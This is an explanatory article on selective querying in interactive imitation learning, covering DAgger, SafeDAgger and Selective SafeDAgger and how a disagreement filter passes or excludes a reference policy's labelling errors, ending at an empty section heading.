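# Selective querying in imitation learning: which states a learner records when its reference policies are imperfect

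## How a learner gathers labels from a reference policy

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task by copying the decisions of a reference policy that can already do it. The reference may be a person, a hand-written program or a stronger model. This approach suits tasks where good behaviour is easier to show than to specify, such as driving a car or picking up a wet cup. In interactive imitation learning, the learner attempts the task during training and, in the situations its own actions lead to, can request the action the reference would have taken. Each request is called a query. Answering queries takes a lot of time when the reference is a person, so selective methods query only some situations or keep only some of the answers. References also make mistakes, and it is an open question how far selection keeps those mistakes out of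 the training data.

### Behaviour cloning and drift

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) applies this to driving. The state is the full situation on the road: the lanes, the other cars, and the vehicle's position. The observation is the part of the state the policy receives, here one frame from a front-facing camera. The action is a steering angle between −1 and 1 and a decision whether to brake. The reference policy is a rule-based controller that reads the true state from the simulator. Zhang and Cho assume it is good but not necessarily optimal.

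The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning. The reference performs the task, a recorder stores each observation with the action taken, and the learner fits those pairs as it would any other supervised dataset. For steering, Zhang and Cho minimise the average squared difference between the two policies' actions over N recorded observations oₙ, where π is the learner and π\* the reference:

(1/N) Σ ‖π(oₙ) − π\*(oₙ)‖²

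When the learner chooses its action from a list, the usual loss is −ln π(a | s), which grows as the learner gives less probability to the reference's action a in state s. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that cloning treats the reference as if it acted optimally. If the reference overshoots turns, the learner learns to overshoot them too.

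Cloning has a second weakness, which appears even with a perfect reference. Suppose a careful driver keeps a car near the centre of its lane. Nearly every recorded frame shows a centred car, and nearly every recorded action is a tiny adjustment. The clone fits this data well, but on one bend it steers slightly too far left. The camera now shows a view that the driver never produced, so the clone has no example of the right response. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the car moves further from the states in the data. Covariate shift is this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states that the learner's own actions lead to.

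*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives two video game examples of learners that failed to recover from mistakes because their training data showed little or no recovery. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a controller learned to steer from a person's laps of a track that floats in space. Adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and did little to teach recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the learner often got stuck against an obstacle. The reference always jumped from further back, so the data had no example of getting free.

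If a clone errs with probability ε per step on the reference's states, and the cost of each step is at most 1, its extra cost over T steps can reach T²ε in the worst case. The bound grows with T² because the first error can come at any of the T steps and can lead to mistakes at every step after it. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, a constant error rate would produce an average of 0.1 errors per run, while the bound allows an extra cost of 10.

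More recent theoretical results are worse for robots and in some ways better elsewhere. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a physically stable system. It also reports that demonstrations with good coverage avoid the problem. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), error grows at most quadratically in discrete settings, and a different training loss can remove the dependence on length altogether. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that error grows strongly with length for cloning, and suggests that this happens mainly because the learner cannot represent the reference's behaviour, and less because of a shortage of samples.

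### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), and most selective methods are modifications of it. It runs in rounds:

1. The reference performs the task, and a first learner trains on the resulting pairs.
2. In round i, the reference and the current learner share control. At each step the reference acts with probability βᵢ and the learner acts otherwise.
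3. The reference labels every state visited in that round with the action it would take there, whoever actually acted.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new learner trains on the whole set.
5. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever learner did best on validation runs.

The mixing weight β normally falls towards zero, so that the learner gradually takes over. The simplest schedule drops it from 1 to 0 after the first round. In the Mario experiment, where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long, halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980 for the abrupt drop. Ross and colleagues suspect that early learners got stuck and filled the data with near-copies of one situation, and that an occasional action from the reference policy got Mario moving again. After 15 rounds on the kart track, DAgger produced a policy that never fell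 off.

DAgger only adds to its dataset, so a wrong label from the first round is still there in the twentieth. It also queries the reference policy once for each visited state. The kart experiment collected about 1,000 states a round for 20 rounds, or about 20,000 labels, and the Mario experiment collected 5,000 a round, or 100,000 labels. Labeling that many states is feasible for a planning program but tiring for a person.

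This method is still in use. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to small language models that repair software, with a larger model as the reference. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, the learner with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% and the one with 8 billion solved 29.8%, which is 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above the best competing training method.

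DAgger comes with a guarantee. Write J for the total cost that a policy runs up over a task. Given enough rounds and a suitable loss function, at least one of the learners satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(reference) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average disagreement with the reference that any single policy available to the learner could reach over all the collected rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the reference takes over immediately afterwards. When the reference can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². When it cannot, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

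The right-hand side of the inequality includes the reference's own cost, J(reference), so the guarantee concerns closeness to the reference rather than good driving. If the reference clips the kerb on every tight left turn, a learner that clips it in the same places has no disagreement with the reference, and further queries only make the copy more faithful. The inequality allows the learner to do better than its reference, but nothing in the procedure pushes it to.

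The guarantee is also weak when ε is large, and DAgger can make ε large. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, observe that a learner's early mistakes lead it into states that require complicated recoveries, which are harder to learn than the task itself. They construct a case where cloning converges to the best policy as data accumulate, while DAgger may converge to a worse one. This is consistent with the result of Ross and colleagues, which compares the learner only with the best single policy for the states it collected.

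### Whether the choice of states matters

DAgger changes two things at once: it labels different states, and it adds labels. An experiment on robotic object retrieval separates the two. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot arm to push objects aside until a gripper could reach a target. The reference is a simulated policy that knows where every object is. The learner has to cope with a camera view that the arm keeps blocking. The authors compared training sets of equal size:

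| States in the training data | Labels | Success on 511 test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's runs only | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Reference's runs only | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three DAgger rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |

With the same number of labels, labeling the learner's states instead of states from the reference's own runs improved results by 21.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.3 to 23.9). Quadrupling the labels on the reference's own runs produced only about half that improvement. The design is sound in the most important respects. Each policy received 10,000 training updates, the results are averaged over three random seeds, and the test scenes were not used to choose the models.

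Boyalakuntla and colleagues do not describe how they drew the 26,373 learner states. They first had to train a learner on the reference's runs, so the second row required more than 26,373 labels in total. The comparison is good evidence about which states to train on but weaker evidence about the total number of labels needed. It compares learner states with reference states, so it does not show whether some learner states are worth more than others, which a selective method depends on. It also hardly tests the effect of label errors, since this reference succeeds in 96.7% of scenes.

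DAgger does not always have a clear advantage over cloning. On 100 simulated grid mazes, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger beat cloning when the learner was a simple linear model, but the gap became negligible with deep decision trees. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) tested several kinds of reference and found meaningful gains from DAgger mainly for the one with full information. Labels on the learner's own states may help most when the learner cannot fully match its reference, as was the case for the robot with the blocked camera.

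### Who acts, whether to query, what to record

In each state, every interactive method decides who acts, whether to query the reference, and whether to record the state, which means adding it to the training data with an action label. Papers often tie these decisions together, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a result.

In DAgger, the weight β determines whether the reference or the learner acts, but the reference labels every state and every label enters the data. Li and colleagues also separate acting from labelling. Their larger model supplies an action at every turn, even when the environment carries out the smaller model's action. In HG-DAgger, a variant from 2019, a person watches the learner and provides new labels by taking control when it struggles. The person's decision to take over therefore determines who acts, which states are labelled and which labels enter the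 data. SafeDAgger, proposed by Zhang and Cho and the first case discussed below, also combines these three choices, but a trained classifier makes the decision.

Recording can also be a separate step. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a system named Sirius that reweights its stored data after collection, using the history of human interventions to judge which samples to trust. The survey treats the authority to collect data, the timing of queries and the weighting of samples as separate choices. *DISEIL* (2026) likewise distinguishes the score used to pass control to the reference policy from the weight later given to that policy's actions in training.

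The order of the decisions limits what information each can use. The rule that makes them, called a gate, computes a score for the state and compares it with a threshold. A gate that works before the query can avoid requesting a label, but it can't use the reference's answer. It can instead use predicted disagreement, an estimate from the observation alone of how far the two policies' actions would differ, or novelty, which is how unlike the recorded states the new one is. A gate that works after the query can measure the observed disagreement directly, but by then the reference has already supplied the label. A low query rate (the share of visited states in which the learner asks) is therefore a different achievement from a small dataset. Safety is separate from both, because a reference can take control for ten seconds to prevent a crash without anyone training on those ten seconds.

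### How a reference can be wrong

If the reference were always right, these decisions would affect only cost and speed. But references fail in several ways, and additional data helps with some of these failures more than others.

A random slip is an error that would probably not recur in the same state, such as accidentally pressing the wrong button. Laskey and colleagues simulated such slips by replacing labels at random with probability 0.3. Cloning and DAgger both still reached the performance of the error-free reference, but needed more data. Slips average out over several labels from similar states, but a method that limits its queries collects fewer of these labels.

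A systematic error recurs in similar states, so extra labels from the same source only repeat it. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, studied such errors in driving, where people may habitually correct too much or too little, or too early or too late. They had 34 people use a steering wheel to correct recorded runs in a simulator, and used a path planner to compute near-ideal steering for comparison. Because much of the error was predictable, a model that learned each person's habits was able to improve that person's labels by 63%.

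Human labels can also be late or careless. A late label attaches a sensible action to the wrong moment. A late takeover is a subtler problem, because each action may be right for the state in which it occurs. If the supervisor grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives this example and measures the effect on a simulated humanoid, using datasets of equal size and a programmed reference. Average reward under HG-DAgger fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

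How the learner asks for labels also affects their quality. In DAgger, people usually name the right action without feeling its result. In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a group. After 60 runs, the robots that learned from ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those that learned from after-the-fact corrections. Letting the person act some of the time doesn't easily solve the problem, since *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constantly switching control makes the system oscillate and makes good corrections hard to give.

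References also change over time. Zhang and Cho warn that constant labelling exhausts a human operator. Zhu and colleagues expect people to pay less attention as the learner improves, because they start to trust it to recover from small errors. In their driving sessions, supervisors sometimes missed the moment to intervene and sometimes waited to see whether the car would correct itself. The same state may therefore get a different response in the third hour than in the first, and an aggregated dataset contains both responses.

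Correct labels can mislead a learner when the reference policy has information the learner lacks. In Boyalakuntla and colleagues' work, the reference policy has access to the positions of objects that the arm hides from the learner. Two arrangements can therefore look identical to the learner but need different pushes, so their correct labels seem to conflict. More queries cannot supply the missing information, but memory of earlier views can supply part of it. Removing the learner's memory lowered its success rate from 90.7% to 85.8%.

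Contradictions also arise between references, or within one reference that uses several good methods. *Physical AI* gives the example of picking up a cup by the handle or the rim. A learner that minimises squared error moves towards the average of the two demonstrations, and its gripper may close on neither the handle nor the rim. Minimising absolute error instead favours the median of each coordinate, which can still combine parts of two good grasps into a bad one.

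## SafeDAgger: recording the states where the learner is predicted to deviate

DAgger queries the reference in every state the learner visits, including many where the learner would have acted much as the reference does. Zhang and Cho proposed SafeDAgger in 2016 to avoid these queries. It adds a second network that predicts, from the camera image alone, whether the learner's steering differs from the reference's by more than a set amount. When the network predicts that it does, the reference drives and the state is added to the training data. Otherwise, the learner drives and the state is not recorded.

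Zhang and Cho first called this second network a safety policy. The published version, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (2017), calls it a safety classifier, which is a better name because the network classifies states and does not steer the car.

### From a steering difference to a gate

The method starts from the observed disagreement between the two policies, which Zhang and Cho call the deviation. For an observation o it is

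ε(o) = ‖π(o) − π\*(o)‖²

with π and π\* as before. In their driving experiment only the steering angle enters this formula. The decision to brake does not.

Because calculating ε requires a query, Zhang and Cho use it only to make training targets for the classifier. They fix a threshold τ and, for each observation that already has a reference label, set

c\*(o) = 0 if ε(o) > τ, and 1 otherwise

A target of 1 means "safe" only in the sense that the learner's action is close to the reference's, so a state can get this label even if both actions would steer into a wall.

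The experiment uses τ = 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the learner steers at 0.10 and the reference at 0.14, the squared difference is 0.0016, which is below τ, so the target is 1. If the reference steers at 0.17 instead, the squared difference is 0.0049, which is above τ, so the target is 0.

The classifier outputs c(o), its estimate of the probability that the target is 1. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy over N labelled observations:

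−(1/N) Σ [c\*(oₙ) ln c(oₙ) + (1 − c\*(oₙ)) ln(1 − c(oₙ))]

When the target is 0, an output of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the sum, while an output of 0.1 adds about 0.1. The penalty is symmetric, so a missed deviation adds as much as an equally confident false alarm. On the road, however, a false alarm only wastes a query, whereas a missed deviation leaves the learner in control while it deviates from the reference policy. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a later extension of the method, sets the classifier's cut-off at a probability of one half. A developer more concerned about crashes than queries could move that cut-off as well as τ.

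The classifier takes the visual features computed by the learner's last convolutional layer and passes them through two further layers. Reusing these features saves computation, but it limits the classifier to the information that the learner's network extracts from the image. For example, the classifier cannot detect a distant car if the features don't represent it.

### The algorithm

The whole procedure runs as follows:

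1. The reference drives and produces two labelled datasets, D₀ for the learner and D_safe for the classifier.
2. The first learner trains on D₀.
3. The first classifier trains on D₀ and D_safe together, with targets that depend on how far this learner deviates from the reference in each frame.
4. The car drives with both policies on board. At every step the classifier evaluates the current frame. An output of 1 leaves the learner in control, and an output of 0 gives that step to the reference.
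5. Subset selection keeps only the frames with an output of 0, each with the reference's action as its label.
6. These frames join all the earlier training data.
7. A new learner trains on the enlarged dataset.
8. A new classifier trains on the same dataset plus D_safe, with fresh targets for the new learner.
9. Steps 4 to 8 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the procedure returns the last learner together with the last classifier.

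The reference therefore labels exactly the frames in which it drives, and exactly those frames enter the data.

Handing control to the reference policy affects which states the learner trains on. Suppose the learner drifts towards the edge of its lane and the classifier outputs 0 for the next two seconds. The reference's steering produces every frame after the first, so most of the new data shows a recovery in progress. When the learner drives alone under DAgger, the data also shows what happens without intervention, including the crash. Zhang and Cho consider the handover an advantage because the car travels much farther before anything goes wrong.

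D_safe contains frames that the learner never trains on, so the learner's deviations there are a more representative sample of its mistakes. By step 8, the learner has just been fitted to the frames in the main dataset, so its deviations on those frames have shrunk. A classifier trained only on those frames would get mostly targets of 1 and could learn to classify everything as safe.

D_safe contains only the reference's own driving. The classifier gets frames from outside the reference's usual path through the main dataset, on which the learner has already trained. It therefore has the least evidence about unfamiliar states, which are the ones it most needs to catch. Zhang and Cho, however, argue that a separate training set makes the classifier more robust to unseen states than the learner, and that telling safe from unsafe may be easier than choosing a steering angle. For instance, the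 classifier might only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. In their sample frames, the first classifier did seem to respond mainly to other cars and to the start of sharp curves. But they report no error rates for it, so the paper doesn't show how often it missed a large deviation.

### The TORCS experiment

Zhang and Cho tested the method in TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator. They repainted the road surfaces of ten tracks to look like multi-lane highways, used seven for training and validation, and kept three for testing. Each training track had 40 other cars on it.

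The rule-based reference follows its lane at up to the speed limit. When a slower car is ahead, it changes lane if a neighbouring lane is free and brakes if not. The learner gets a colour image of 160 by 72 pixels. During training it also learns to predict ten facts that it isn't given at test time, such as whether there is a lane to the left and how far away the next car is. Zhang and Cho found that adding these targets worked much better than training on steering and braking alone. Each labelled frame therefore includes these facts as well as an action, and a human driver could not easily supply them thirty times a second.

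To choose τ, they trained the first learner and plotted its squared steering errors on its own training examples. A threshold of 0.0025 classed 77.7% of the examples as safe, close to their aim of marking about a fifth as unsafe. The threshold is in effect a percentile of one network's errors, and it isn't based on evidence that a car becomes dangerous at a steering difference of 0.05 (the square root of 0.0025).

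Zhang and Cho then ran three rounds, in which SafeDAgger recorded 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 frames. DAgger labelled up to 390,000 frames in each round, and Zhang and Cho drew random samples of the same sizes from these so that both methods trained on equal amounts of data.

Zhang and Cho report that SafeDAgger makes up to 39 times fewer queries than DAgger. That ratio holds only in the third round, when DAgger uses 390,000 labels and SafeDAgger uses 10,000. The ratio is at most 13 in the first two rounds and at most about 17 over all three. At the simulator's 30 steps per second, SafeDAgger's 70,000 frames take about 39 minutes of the reference policy's time, while a single full DAgger round takes more than three and a half hours. Neither count includes the initial data.

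Even 17 is a generous figure, because the comparison method discarded at least nine labels in ten whenever it collected the full 390,000, and it chose which to keep at random. A developer who wants 30,000 random frames can pick the frames first and query only those. This version of DAgger would produce the same kind of training set as the comparison method with the same number of labels as SafeDAgger, at least with a programmed reference that can label stored states. The experiment therefore tests whether a learner improves more from 30,000 selected frames than from 30,000 random ones.

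Each policy drove up to three laps on each test track, with and without traffic, and a run ended when the car left the road. Zhang and Cho measured the laps completed, the damage per lap from hitting other cars, and the squared steering error. With the learner driving alone, SafeDAgger improved faster than DAgger on laps and damage, and it drove perfectly after the third round. Its steering also approached the reference's faster. A policy trained by supervised learning on the reference's own runs did not reach perfect driving, even with more data.

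A "perfect" policy only has to complete three laps on each of three tracks, and even the weaker policies have plotted averages between two and three laps. Damage per lap separates the policies better, with values that reach into the hundreds.

Zhang and Cho also tested each learner with the classifier running and the reference ready to take over. This combination was perfect from the start, when the learner had gone through supervised learning only. At that stage, the reference controlled the car 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. Because the learner had help in the hardest tenth of the drive, the perfect result shows little about the learner itself. The change in the reference's share is more informative. It fell from round to round, and fell much faster with SafeDAgger's learners than with DAgger's.

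A person serving as the reference policy can't take over a car in a thirtieth of a second, so Zhang and Cho also trained a classifier to predict the deviation one second ahead. They observed a similar trend and concluded that the method was realistic enough to deploy.

### One threshold with two jobs

Zhang and Cho note that SafeDAgger becomes the original DAgger, with the learner always in control, if τ exceeds every deviation. They therefore argue that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee, provided τ rises gradually over the rounds.

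The remark is right about which policy drives. With a very large τ, every target is 1, so the classifier learns to output 1 and the reference never takes over. But step 5 records only frames where the classifier outputs 0, and there are none. The dataset therefore never grows, and each new learner trains on the same initial demonstrations. Recovering DAgger would also require removing the selection step and labeling every frame.

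At the other extreme, with τ near zero, nearly every frame has a target of 0, so the reference policy drives nearly all the time and the algorithm records nearly every frame.

| Value of τ | Who drives | What enters the data | What the learner trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | The reference, almost always | Almost every frame | More and more of the reference's own driving |
| Intermediate | The learner, until the classifier predicts a large deviation | Frames in which the reference has control | The initial data plus recoveries |
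| Above every deviation | The learner, always | Nothing | The initial data only |

SafeDAgger reduces to behaviour cloning at both extremes of τ, with a growing dataset when τ is very low and a fixed one when τ is very high, so it differs from cloning only at values in between. Raising τ step by step, as the argument about the guarantee requires, would therefore cut off the supply of data if the selection step stayed in place. In practice, Zhang and Cho kept τ fixed and found that the reference's share of control fell anyway. Their argument about the guarantee therefore does not cover the algorithm that drove well in their experiments.

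In the useful range, τ sets both the limit on the learner's errors and the number of labels, so a developer can't choose them independently. Raising τ reduces the number of labels, but it also lets the learner keep control with larger steering errors, including next to a barrier. A team worried about crashes can lower τ, but it will then collect labels on many frames that the learner had nearly right. No value of τ lets the learner move far from the reference's path while the reference labels the states it reaches, which is the procedure that made DAgger work.

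There is still a sensible case for using one threshold both to hand over control and to choose which states to record. Once a person is driving, their actions provide labels with no extra work. Separate thresholds would mean asking the person for labels while the learner drives, which is tiring and error-prone, and which SafeDAgger was meant to avoid.

Even when it only decides when to hand over control, a fixed limit on disagreement is a crude measure of danger. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) point out in *DropoutDAgger* that a car in the middle of an open road can tolerate a large steering error, while a car beside a wall cannot. A single value of τ will therefore be too strict on the open road or too lax beside the wall. They tested an idealised version of the rule that labels every state and measures the true deviation at each step instead of predicting it with a classifier.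 On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the learner and reference together scored worse than the reference alone, even though they had chosen the threshold by grid search. When a simulated car had to find its way out of a room, the rule kept the car safe but produced a weaker learner than their own method did.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) identifies a further problem by mapping the states where the idealised rule lets the learner act. The task was to balance a pendulum, which has only two state variables, so a grid of states could cover the whole space. The permitted states were scattered, many of them far from any training data and often in dangerous regions, where the learner's output matched the reference's only by chance. A learner can match the reference in one state without having learned anything about the situation, and its next action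 may be badly wrong. The fault is in the rule the classifier is trained to predict, so a better classifier would only reproduce it more accurately. Both studies labelled every state, so they provide evidence about the handover of control but do not test the selection of data.

### What the experiment leaves open

Zhang and Cho tried only one value of τ, so their results don't show how much the choice matters. Later experiments with LazyDAgger suggest that it can matter a great deal. LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's classifier but adds a second threshold for handing control back. In *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) ran it with five pairs of thresholds on six simulated tasks. On a four-legged walker, the final reward was about 8,000 with the two lowest pairs and 5,241 with the highest. On the simplest task, balancing a pole, it fell from a perfect 1,000 to 24. These drops would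 be expected if high thresholds leave the learner with too few labels. The two humanoid tasks showed no such trend, and their scores varied widely between runs.

The explanation for SafeDAgger's faster progress is also untested. Zhang and Cho conjecture that it comes from automated curriculum learning, in which the classifier picks examples of suitable difficulty for the current learner in each round. They may be right, but two simpler explanations also fit the results. First, hard frames are a minority, so a random sample of 30,000 contains far fewer of them than a selected one, and this difference alone could account for the gain, regardless of the order of the rounds. Second, the learner drove alone during data collection under DAgger, while the reference policy repeatedly took over under SafeDAgger, so the two methods recorded frames from different places on the road.

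Two more runs would have separated these possibilities. In one, the reference would take over as in SafeDAgger, but the training set would be a random sample of all the frames from the drive. In the other, the learner would drive alone, and the classifier would only choose which frames to label. The curriculum explanation could be tested by training a new learner on the whole final dataset at once. If it drove just as well, the gradual increase in difficulty would not have mattered. Without such runs, the experiment supports SafeDAgger as a whole, but gives weaker support to the claim that selecting frames is what makes it work.

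More important for data quality, Zhang and Cho did not add any faults to the reference or corrupt its labels. It was a competent TORCS controller with access to the true state. The classifier's target measures only how closely the two policies agree, so when they deviate, the target doesn't show which policy is wrong. Zhang and Cho acknowledge in their conclusion that the reference's quality bounds the quality of the learned policy. To get past this limit, they suggest fine-tuning the learner afterwards by other means, such as reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error on a reward. They do not suggest that the selection step could overcome the limit.

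Because the deviation leaves out the brake, SafeDAgger can miss states where the learner fails to brake. If a slow car is ahead and no lane is free, for example, the reference and the learner might both steer straight while only the reference brakes. Their steering is identical, so ε is 0 and the target is "safe". A classifier that learned this target perfectly would leave the learner in control and would not record the frame. In the experiment, the final learner drove in traffic without damage, so the omission did no visible harm there. Zhang and Cho note that the error measure can change with the task. A task where stopping matters would need a measure that includes the brake.

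The experiment also involved no people, although the cost of human labels was its main motivation. Zhang and Cho's slides list real-world tests and the use of information from earlier frames as future work. The number of labels is only part of the burden on a human supervisor. Hoque and colleagues found that SafeDAgger often switches control back and forth, because a new classifier output determines who has control at each step. If the classifier wrongly outputs 1 just after a takeover, control returns to the learner almost immediately. Ten takeovers of two steps each yield as many labels as two takeovers of ten steps, but they interrupt the person five times as often. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) adds that the classifier needs upkeep and tuning, and that a cautious one can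 still query the reference often.

Later papers compare against several different rules under the name "SafeDAgger", so a poor score for one of them is weak evidence about the original. Menda and colleagues' version has no classifier and no subset selection. The version in *ASkDAgger* (2025) replaces the classifier with the learner's own estimate of how valuable its action is, because Zhang and Cho likened their classifier to a value function, which estimates the future reward from a given state. That comparison holds only if the learner is rewarded for acting exactly as the reference does.

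### Selective SafeDAgger

SafeDAgger treats all unsafe frames alike. If a learner handles straights well but fast right-hand bends badly, a small deviation on a straight can still use up a query that would help more in a bend. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with Selective SafeDAgger, which replaces the two-way classifier with a seven-way one. One class is for safe frames, and the other six combine low or high speed with a left turn, a right turn or a straight road.

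Bicer and colleagues derive the targets from thresholds they set by hand to suit the car's dynamics. A frame is unsafe if the learner's steering and speed together differ from the reference's by more than 0.5, which they equate with 0.25° of steering and 1 metre per second of speed. A steering angle of 0.25° separates turns from straights. The threshold between low and high speed is 10 metres per second in turns and 13.75 on straights. Their deviation measure includes speed, unlike the original, so a learner that fails to slow down counts as unsafe.

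Before each round, the method computes a weakness score for each unsafe class from the initial dataset, which is already labeled and so requires no new queries. The score is the class's mean error multiplied by the share of its frames whose error lies within one standard deviation of that mean. The two classes with the highest scores are the targets for new data. When the car enters a state in one of them, the reference takes over and the method adds the frames to the dataset. In unsafe classes with a mean error below 1, the learner keeps driving and the method records nothing. The reference also takes over in any remaining unsafe class, until the round reaches its limit of 320 queries.

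This makes control depend less strictly on τ, because a frame can now exceed the threshold without causing a handover. Control and recording remain linked, since the recorded frames are still the ones in which the reference drives.

Bicer and colleagues tested the method in AirSim, a driving and drone simulator from Microsoft, with a rule-based reference and 2,800 initial images. Selective SafeDAgger and SafeDAgger each made 3,200 queries over ten rounds. In the first round, fast right turns had the highest weakness score, 0.694, and fast left turns came next with 0.321. Over the whole run about 92% of the selective method's queries went to these two classes. Its error was lower than SafeDAgger's after every round, and it was also lower on three tracks that neither learner had seen:

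| Unseen track | SafeDAgger, mean error | Selective SafeDAgger, mean error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5518 | 0.4794 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.4986 | 0.3295 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.3632 | 0.3254 | 10% |

The design is fairer than the original TORCS comparison because both methods had the same query budget, but it is weaker in other respects. Bicer and colleagues measure error as the average distance from the reference's actions and do not report crashes or completed laps, so a 10% reduction in error may not mean better driving. They also do not report how much the results varied across repeated runs. The learner keeps control in some unsafe frames where SafeDAgger would have let the reference policy drive, so the gain may again come partly from which policy was driving.

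The weakness score also has a flaw. Slow right turns received 38 queries in the first round and none afterwards. Bicer and colleagues attribute this class's low score to the training track, which has few such turns. That is a poor reason to stop querying them, because another road may have many slow right turns.

Concentrating the labels also makes their accuracy more important. Nine in ten new labels come from fast turns, so a reference that habitually cut those corners would put the same fault into much of the new data. Bicer and colleagues chose a programmed reference because human drivers mislabel frames when they cannot feel the effect of their steering, so their experiment avoids this risk but does not measure it.

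## What a disagreement filter does to the reference's mistakes

Zhang and Cho used a competent reference, so their experiment doesn't show what a disagreement filter does with a faulty one. Simple arithmetic gives a first answer, which depends heavily on whether the filter is applied before or after the reference is queried.

### Selecting on observed disagreement

The following numbers are an illustration. A learner visits 10,000 states, each with one right action and one wrong one. The reference is wrong in 5% of states and the learner in 20%, and their errors are independent:

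| | Learner right | Learner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| Reference wrong | 400 | 100 |

A developer who records everything gets 10,000 labels, of which 500 (5%) are wrong and 1,900 (19%) are useful corrections, meaning right labels in states where the learner was wrong. A developer who records only observed disagreements gets 2,300 labels, of which 1,900 (82.6%) are useful corrections and 400 (17.4%) are wrong. The filter more than quadruples the share of useful corrections, but it also more than triples the share of wrong labels.

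The filter excludes 100 of the reference's 500 mistakes, but the learner already makes those 100, so excluding them doesn't protect the learner. The filter lets through the other 400, which are all the labels that could turn a right action into a wrong one.

If r is the reference's error rate and l the learner's, the share of wrong labels among the disagreements is

r(1 − l) / [r(1 − l) + l(1 − r)]

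The share of recorded labels that are wrong passes one half as soon as the learner makes fewer errors than the reference. When the learner's error rate falls to 5%, the filter records 950 labels, of which 475 are wrong. At 1%, it records 590, of which 495 (84%) are wrong. The number of wrong labels has risen from 400 to 495 while the number of disagreements has fallen from 2,300 to 590, a drop that a developer might reasonably take as a sign that training is going well.

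The 7,600 discarded labels could also have helped outweigh the reference's mistakes. Suppose the learner sees 100 nearly identical frames of a bend and steers correctly in all of them, but the reference gives the wrong label in five. A full record contains 95 right labels and five wrong ones, so the right labels easily outweigh the wrong ones. The filter records only the five wrong labels. Older data may still outweigh them, but only if it covers that bend.

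With more than two actions, the filter keeps out even fewer mistakes, because the two policies can choose different wrong actions. If there are ten actions and each wrong one is equally likely, the policies make the same mistake in only about 11 of the 100 states where both are wrong. The other 89 count as disagreements, which raises the share of wrong labels to 20.5%.

### Selecting on predicted disagreement

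Measuring every disagreement takes 10,000 queries, even though the developer keeps only 2,300 labels. A gate that predicts disagreement needs only 2,300 queries. It also decides before the reference gives a label, so it cannot select a label because it is a slip.

Suppose the reference's errors are all random slips, unrelated to the gate's choice of states. About 5% of the 2,300 labels will then be wrong, so the number of wrong labels falls from 500 to about 115, but their share doesn't change. The gate's accuracy affects only how useful the correct labels are. An ideal gate would include all 2,000 states where the learner is wrong and get a correct label for about 1,900 of them. A gate that chose states at random would also record about 115 wrong labels, but only 437 useful corrections.

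A classifier can, however, learn to predict systematic errors. Suppose the reference always cuts the corner on tight left bends, while the learner has generalised from gentler bends and takes them properly. The labelled frames show a large deviation in every such bend, so the classifier learns to hand those bends to the reference, and the gate requests labels exactly where they are wrong. If all the reference's errors are of this kind and the classifier predicts every disagreement correctly, it selects the same 2,300 states as the filter on observed disagreement, with the same 400 wrong labels.

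| What the developer records | Queries | Labels | Wrong labels | Useful corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,900 |
| Observed disagreements | 10,000 | 2,300 | 400 (17.4%) | 1,900 |
| Predicted disagreements, random slips | 2,300 | 2,300 | about 115 (5%) | 437 to 1,900 |
| Predicted disagreements, predictable systematic errors | 2,300 | 2,300 | 400 (17.4%) | 1,900 |

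### Mistakes that both policies share

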